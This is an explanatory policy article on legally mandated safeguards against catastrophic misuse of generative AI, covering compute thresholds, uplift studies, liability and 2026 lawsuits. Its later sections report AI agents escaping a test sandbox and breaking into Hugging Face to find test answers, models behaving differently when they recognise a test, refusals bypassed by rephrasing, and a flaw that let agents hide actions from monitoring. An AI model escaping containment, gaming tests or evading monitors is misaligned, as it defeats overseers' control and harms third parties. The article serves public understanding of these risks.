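# Mandatory safeguards against catastrophic misuse of generative AI, and how courts and regulators treat "catastrophic risk"

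## What are catastrophic risk and mandatory safeguards?

In AI law and policy, catastrophic risk is the danger that an AI model will contribute to a single event that causes very large harm, such as a chemical attack or the collapse of a power grid. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of that harm. Safeguards become mandatory once a legislature, regulator or court can penalise a company for leaving them out. Most safeguards now in use began as company policy. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, state officials and some AI companies have argued for making them law, at least for frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train.

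### How developers build a model, and how laws measure it

A generative model is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Developers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual steps. Developers first gather an enormous body of text and other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between its artificial neurons whenever it makes a mistake. The strengths of those connections are the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. In post-training, developers reward the responses they want and penalise the ones they don't.

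Developers then build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, adds a chat window, web access and filters to the model GPT-5. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and act with little supervision turns it into an agent. The difference between model and product matters for safety law because some safeguards are built into the model's weights, while others exist only in the product and don't apply to someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

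A law that covers only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before their capabilities are known. Most drafters have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an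 explainer on the state's 2025 law. Both laws also count fine-tuning and other later training, whereas researchers' estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, so the legal count for a model can differ from a researcher's estimate.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is growing fast. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, and projects that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

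Compute is still a rough guide to danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have effectively doubled the training budget about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about two and a half years later, and a developer can reach it without crossing California's threshold. The article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and continuing to update it.

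### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. The standard example is a would-be attacker with no laboratory training who gets a model to troubleshoot the making of a nerve agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. Criminal groups and attackers with ties to states already use general-purpose models in their cyber operations.

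In an accident, the model fails and causes harm that nobody intended. For example, an agent might write faulty code into a hospital's dosing software. Agents make accidents more dangerous because they can act before a person has time to step in.

Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against the intentions of its developer and users. Litigants cite a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts large datasets (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Some experts use the term more strictly. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and concluded in February 2026 that current systems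 lacked the capabilities for that. The July intrusion came later and weakens any claim that the danger is purely hypothetical, but it is evidence only that a model acted without instructions, which falls short of the report's definition.

### Catastrophe and extinction

People in this debate often group catastrophic and existential risks together, even in careful documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a largely Chinese group of experts, puts "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" in a single category. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. A chemical attack that killed two thousand people in one city would be catastrophic but not existential, while an engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be existential. California's statutory threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,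 or over $1 billion in property damage, is much nearer the bottom of this scale than the top. The distinction matters in practice because a legislator can think extinction far-fetched and still want a rule against models that help with nerve agents.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known warning about existential risk from AI. In one sentence, the signatories called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The signatories did not explain how AI could cause extinction or propose a remedy,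 and the statement was influential because of who signed it. Plaintiffs now quote similar warnings by AI executives against the executives' own companies.

At Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from AI. Their declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers both intentional misuse and unintended issues of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but bound nobody to anything beyond further research and cooperation.

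At the next summit, in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued a general declaration on cooperation on 21 May 2024, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The next day, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union agreed that a model could pose "severe risks" if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also agreed to develop shared thresholds for such capabilities. China attended but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

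### The main safeguards

The first safeguard is testing before release. Developers run a model through question sets and simulated tasks to learn whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They also use red teams, who act as attackers and look for weaknesses. The goal is to measure uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to do harm. A clean result is weak evidence of safety because red teams miss things, particularly when they lack time or access. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which can hide a dangerous capability until after release.

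During post-training, developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can still sometimes get around these refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless. Developers therefore add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. The *International AI Safety Report* rates filters as very effective against misuse, though they require extra computing and some attacks still get through.

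Filters and trained refusals help little if someone steals the model's weights, because a thief can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Many developers therefore keep the weights secret. The commitments that companies made at Seoul, as reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include security controls for unreleased weights. Other developers publish their weights for research and commerce, and they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

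Incident reporting is meant for cases where the other measures fail. A developer tells the authorities what went wrong, ideally including near misses, so that others can fix the same flaw. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for such reporting. An outside auditor may examine the model itself or only check whether the company did what it had promised. Both kinds of audit depend on access that companies have commercial reasons to restrict.

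The last resort is suspension, which means halting training, withdrawing a product or shutting a model down. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. It made that decision alone and can reverse it without anyone else's approval.

Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers combine several, a practice known as defence in depth. The usual analogy is a stack of Swiss cheese slices with holes in different places. The analogy holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently, and a cleverly worded request that gets past a model's refusals may well get past its filter too.

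### Degrees of legal compulsion

Any of these safeguards can carry more or less legal force, including a pre-release test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

1. Under a voluntary promise, the company announces that it will run the test, and pays in reputation if it doesn't. At Seoul 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit severe risks, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports.
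2. Under a duty to disclose, the company must publish what it tests and what it found. It may test badly, provided that it tells the truth.
3. Under a duty to follow its own plan, a company that has promised the test and skips it breaks the law. The company still writes the plan.
4. Under a duty to meet an outside standard, a legislature or regulator decides what counts as good enough. New York's RAISE bill, as legislators first sent it to the governor, would have barred deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".
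5. Under prior approval, the model stays off the market, or even untrained, until someone outside the company consents. Medicines work this way in most countries.
6. Under prohibition, no test result is good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that goes by MIRI, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

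AI developers have a mixed record on voluntary safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But as of late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let a British government institute test their models before release had not yet given it that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

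The biggest jump in the list is from holding a developer to its own plan to judging whether that plan is adequate. The state then needs its own standard for an adequate test, and people who can tell whether a test meets it. California's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

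### Rules before harm and liability after it

All six degrees of compulsion apply before anyone is hurt. Liability applies afterward, when someone who has been harmed sues and must show that the defendant is legally responsible. The court can then examine an actual failure instead of predicting which safeguard will matter. Liability can also influence conduct beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But after a catastrophe, a lawsuit comes too late for the people who died, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns.

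Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (FOX 13, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*), accusing the company of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, in effect seeking a prior-approval requirement through a lawsuit. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

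On 14 October eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They want penalties and damages for harm they say ChatGPT has already done to users. They also want self-improving models barred unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Four nonprofits went furthest, asking a San Francisco court in November to halt new models at five companies.

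### Timeline

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's executive order introduces the first compute threshold.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024: The Seoul summit yields a declaration, a ministerial statement and company promises.
- 13 June 2024: The European Union adopts the AI Act.
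- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the first American state law on frontier models.
- 1 June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI.
- July 2026: An OpenAI system hacks into another AI company.
- 28 September 2026: Florida asks a judge to bar new OpenAI models without outside approval.
- 14 October 2026: Eight more states sue OpenAI.
- 12 November 2026: Four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

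## Why do advocates want safeguards required by law?

Advocates argue that the threat of lawsuits is not enough to make AI companies adopt safeguards. They say the harm falls on third parties, a company cannot pay for a loss larger than its assets, competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, people outside the companies cannot see the danger, and some of the harm is permanent.

### Harm to outsiders, and losses nobody can collect

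A powerful model benefits its developer and customers, but if an attacker uses it to poison a city's water, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that weighs only its own costs and gains ignores the harm to these people, so it will spend less on safeguards than the danger warrants.

The moral version of the argument, which requires no calculation, is that exposing people to grave danger without their consent is wrong and a company cannot consent for them, so an elected government should set the limits. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, saying that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

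Tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, is the usual remedy for harm to outsiders, but a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible.

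Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance.

| Per year | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $500 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with it | $250 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $250 million | $10 million |
| Saving minus the $100 million cost | $150 million gain | $90 million loss |

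The company does not buy the safeguard, although society would come out well ahead if it did.

The example assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about expected money, would certainly lose in court and has nothing at stake beyond its assets. The last assumption matters most. The company would break even on the safeguard if it had $200 billion at stake. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's IPO filing. With that amount at stake, the safeguard would save Anthropic about $66 million a year, which is still less than it costs.

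However, shareholders can also lose the value of their shares. Investors expect to value Anthropic at over $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Owners with that much to lose would buy this safeguard. But when the harm is larger, a safeguard can again be worth its cost to society and not to shareholders. If a pandemic with the same odds would do $5 trillion in damage, a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save society $2.5 billion a year and those shareholders at most $500 million.

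### Insurance, reputation and negligence

In the example, full insurance would give the company enough reason to install the safeguard, because an insurer covering the whole $500 billion would charge at least $500 million a year without it and could charge $250 million with it. But a company worth $20 billion has little reason to insure against losses that its owners will never have to pay. Little cover is available, either. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. Adding that much cover to the example raises the company's yearly saving from the safeguard by $150,000.

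Anthropic has warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. If no insurer would sell that coverage, the requirement would amount to a ban.

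Reputational damage adds to what a company can lose. In the example, that damage would have to put another $180 billion at risk before the safeguard paid for itself, which is plausible for a leading developer but not for a small one. Developers also share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation against the whole industry (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Competitors would therefore bear part of the loss from one company's carelessness.

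Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. A standard economic test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Here, a $100 million safeguard would prevent $250 million in expected harm, so a court with all the facts should find the company negligent. But the company would pay only $20 billion in damages, so skipping the safeguard would still have saved it money on average.

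Courts rarely have all the facts. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two shortcomings in current American law: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to get. His remedy for the first is strict liability, which makes defendants pay even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. But strict liability doesn't change the limit on what a court can collect.

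### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

To account for damages too large for a court to collect, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, set high enough to make the developer pay in advance for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $500 billion loss also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a minor accident. No court could collect $480 billion of the catastrophic loss, which amounts to an expected $480 million a year. Punitive damages of $9.6 billion after each minor accident would cost the company the same expected amount. With these damages in place, a safeguard that halved both chances would save the company $250 million a year, so the company would buy it. But if minor accidents came only once a century, the punitive damages would have to be $48 billion, more than the company owns.

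The scheme also works only if companies reduce the catastrophic risk when they prevent smaller harms. A company might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk, and the public would then lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil accepted this objection in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He replied that the formula should give heavy weight to how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Courts would then have to estimate that relationship, but AI has almost no history on which to base an estimate.

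Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk developers impose on others. Liability also has the practical advantage of letting the company, which knows its model best, choose the safeguards. For the very largest losses, Weil's critics have the stronger case unless charging developers in advance works.

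Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both legislation and liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that lawsuits alone cannot ensure safety. But he would hold companies liable only when they are at fault, which rules out Weil's strict liability.

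### Why careful companies fall behind

Safeguards take time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new training monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. A competitor that skips such measures can release sooner. If companies cannot trust one another to hold back, each does better to continue, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Advocates conclude that only a rule binding every company removes the disadvantage of being cautious. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Lawfare recounts that the request gathered tens of thousands of signatures but no laboratory paused.

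Anthropic now says competition limits what it will promise voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety framework committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

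Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a companion post, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. It expected difficulties at higher levels, where protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require government help. Its experience therefore does little to show that competition makes filters against weapons requests unaffordable. The better argument for requiring these filters by law is that some developers may not bother to add them otherwise.

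OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The company did this while Meta was speeding up (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). A pause in September ended within a week. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and tightening security (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents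 probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

### What outsiders cannot see

Insurers, customers and judges can respond only to dangers they know about. Developers hold the test results, activity logs and unreleased models, and have commercial reasons to keep them private. If both points are true, neither prices nor lawsuits will reflect the real risk until someone forces developers to disclose this information or allow inspections.

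After OpenAI's August pause, critics cited by Liu asked how anyone outside the company could check that it had fixed its defences, and pointed out that a safety pause looks much like a training run that has gone badly. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, did get internal access for a pilot review in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

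Inspecting a model does not always show how dangerous it is. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, either. Longer laboratory trials have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A regulator with full access would face the same uncertainty, but it would not have to rely on the company's summary.

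### Harm that money cannot undo

Advocates want models inspected before release, rather than waiting for a lawsuit, because some harms cannot be repaired. Compensation can pay to rebuild a power station, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. Only prevention protects people from irreparable harm, and it has to begin before anyone can prove that the harm was coming.

Amodei came to this position gradually. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the nature of the danger was too unclear for detailed rules in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. By mid-2026 he wanted something like aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate research that would speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. In *We Must Pace the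 Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a figure close to the one in the worked example. This is one executive's forecast, extrapolated from the Hugging Face intrusion, which caused minimal economic damage.

Slowing AI development can also cause permanent harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. The argument from irreversible harm is stronger for targeted safeguards, such as filters on weapons requests, than for slowing the whole field, because filters delay few cures.

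### Sincere warning or self-interest?

At the Security Council in September, Altman said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too great to slow down. Amodei made the promise quoted in the title of The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*. He also asked governments for common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

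Sceptics see Anthropic's support for legal limits as a sales pitch. The blogger Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing department and that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Sceptics can also point to the company's conduct. Amodei made his promise at the United Nations seven months after Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, which is the process Amodei wants the law to limit.

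Self-interest does not explain other facts well. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed. He opposes a broad federal override of stricter state laws, even though it would spare his company much trouble. OpenAI slowed its training while investors were complaining that its revenue lagged behind Anthropic's.

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share filing, but this is weak evidence either way. An IPO expert told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Such warnings protect a company if shareholders later sue, though they are also an odd way to attract buyers.

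Motives matter more for deciding who should write the rules than for deciding whether to have them, since even a sincere company may favour rules that suit it. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but still rejects letting the industry police itself. Amodei agrees at least in part, saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

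## How strong is the evidence of catastrophic misuse?

The case for mandatory safeguards rests on the factual claim that generative models make it easier for people to cause mass harm. Nobody can check this claim for biology by counting attacks, because the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era is effectively zero, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Researchers instead test what models can do, or what people can do with them, and infer the danger from the results. There is more evidence on cyberattacks, because criminals attack networks every day and researchers can build realistic networks for models to break into.

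### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is to write hard problems and compare a model's scores with those of specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting. Some newer tests make the model do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets agents tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In a check in a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA.

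A high score on a question set shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one. Question sets also stop being useful for comparing new models once they all score near the top, as happened with one set of biological weapons questions that OpenAI used.

A red team that gets dangerous help out of a model proves that the model can give it, but provides little evidence of how much ordinary users would gain over a search engine. Researchers need a comparison group to measure that gain. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran an early study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a model and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. However, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect with so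 few teams, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. But these trials are slow and expensive, and no ethical trial can include a real attack.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

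Zhang and colleagues reported the largest gains to date from a computer-based trial. In it, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on problems from eight biosecurity test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

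The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could have got more out of them. But all the written and multiple-choice answers came from just ten people without a science background, so much of the result rests on a small sample.

Laboratory work produced different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models without safety filters as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent),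 compared with five people without (6.6 per cent).

That result doesn't rule out uplift. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Taken together, the evidence from the trial most likely reflects a modest benefit from the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

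This is partly because novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong. The models often made mistakes in DNA design, and people who used them requested the right materials no more often than those who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample.

Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of participants with models to finish, about five times the actual share. Virologists, who know the work best, expected 40 per cent. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3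 to 0.2 per cent. They said a repeat trial showing a fivefold uplift would raise it to 0.7 per cent.

The Active Site trial should reassure people less now than when it ended, because it tested models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass. Anterola and colleagues cite work by Brent and McKelvey, who dispute that hands-on skill is much of a barrier and report that models could already guide a user through recovering a live virus. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, and such people already have laboratory skills and can spot bad advice. However, Active Site made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the project into separate tasks.

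### Planning an attack

Other studies test whether models help people write better attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 non-experts, some of whom used an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

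The study counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the model fell below the threshold in a second round of testing.

This test is strict enough that a model can provide some real help and still be found to give no material uplift. In chemistry, for example, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but that alone could not meet the standard. Specialists also rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 per cent of the biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so every grade is a specialist's guess about what would have worked.

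Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller planning trial in which novices used either the developer's new model or Kimi K3, a rival model. This design measures how much a new release helps compared with an existing model, rather than with the internet alone. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

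### Why developers switched on stronger safeguards

Two leading developers strengthened their biological safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials in which novices worked on acquiring a biological weapon had shown notable uplift and contributed to that decision. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give novices this kind of help, but treated the model as if it could. Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the corresponding level in its framework.

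Later tests at Anthropic show no steady increase in how much its models help. Anterola and colleagues report that in trials with experts, Opus 4 multiplied scores for written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set in advance as its warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Models may also perform worse when they recognise a test.

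The companies' inability to rule out the danger is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a finding that the danger exists. People who quote the companies' announcements as proof are reading too much into them.

### Cyberattacks

Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites cases from 2025 in which models gave attackers meaningful help. Such cases show that attackers want this help and can get it, but not that it could turn an ordinary crime into a catastrophe.

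Capability tests say more about that. The best public one is a simulated company network in which an agent must complete a 32-step attack from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute has run much of the testing, and Anterola and colleagues collected the results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
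| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the others' computing budget, which exaggerates the early part of the rise. But no model released before 2026 ever finished the attack, and within months one was finishing it in more than half of its attempts. Developers have since released stronger models.

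The individual rates are imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Models also do better with more computing power, with no sign yet of a limit, so a model that fails may succeed when given more. And the simulation gives every agent the same entry point, so its success rate does not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

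The two April releases had different consequences under their developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable, added safeguards and set up a trusted access programme. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under it. This is a better example for advocates of mandatory rules than most of the biological evidence, because the capability was measurable and its formal consequences depended on what each company had chosen to include in its framework.

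### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI attack reached a real company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on the models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

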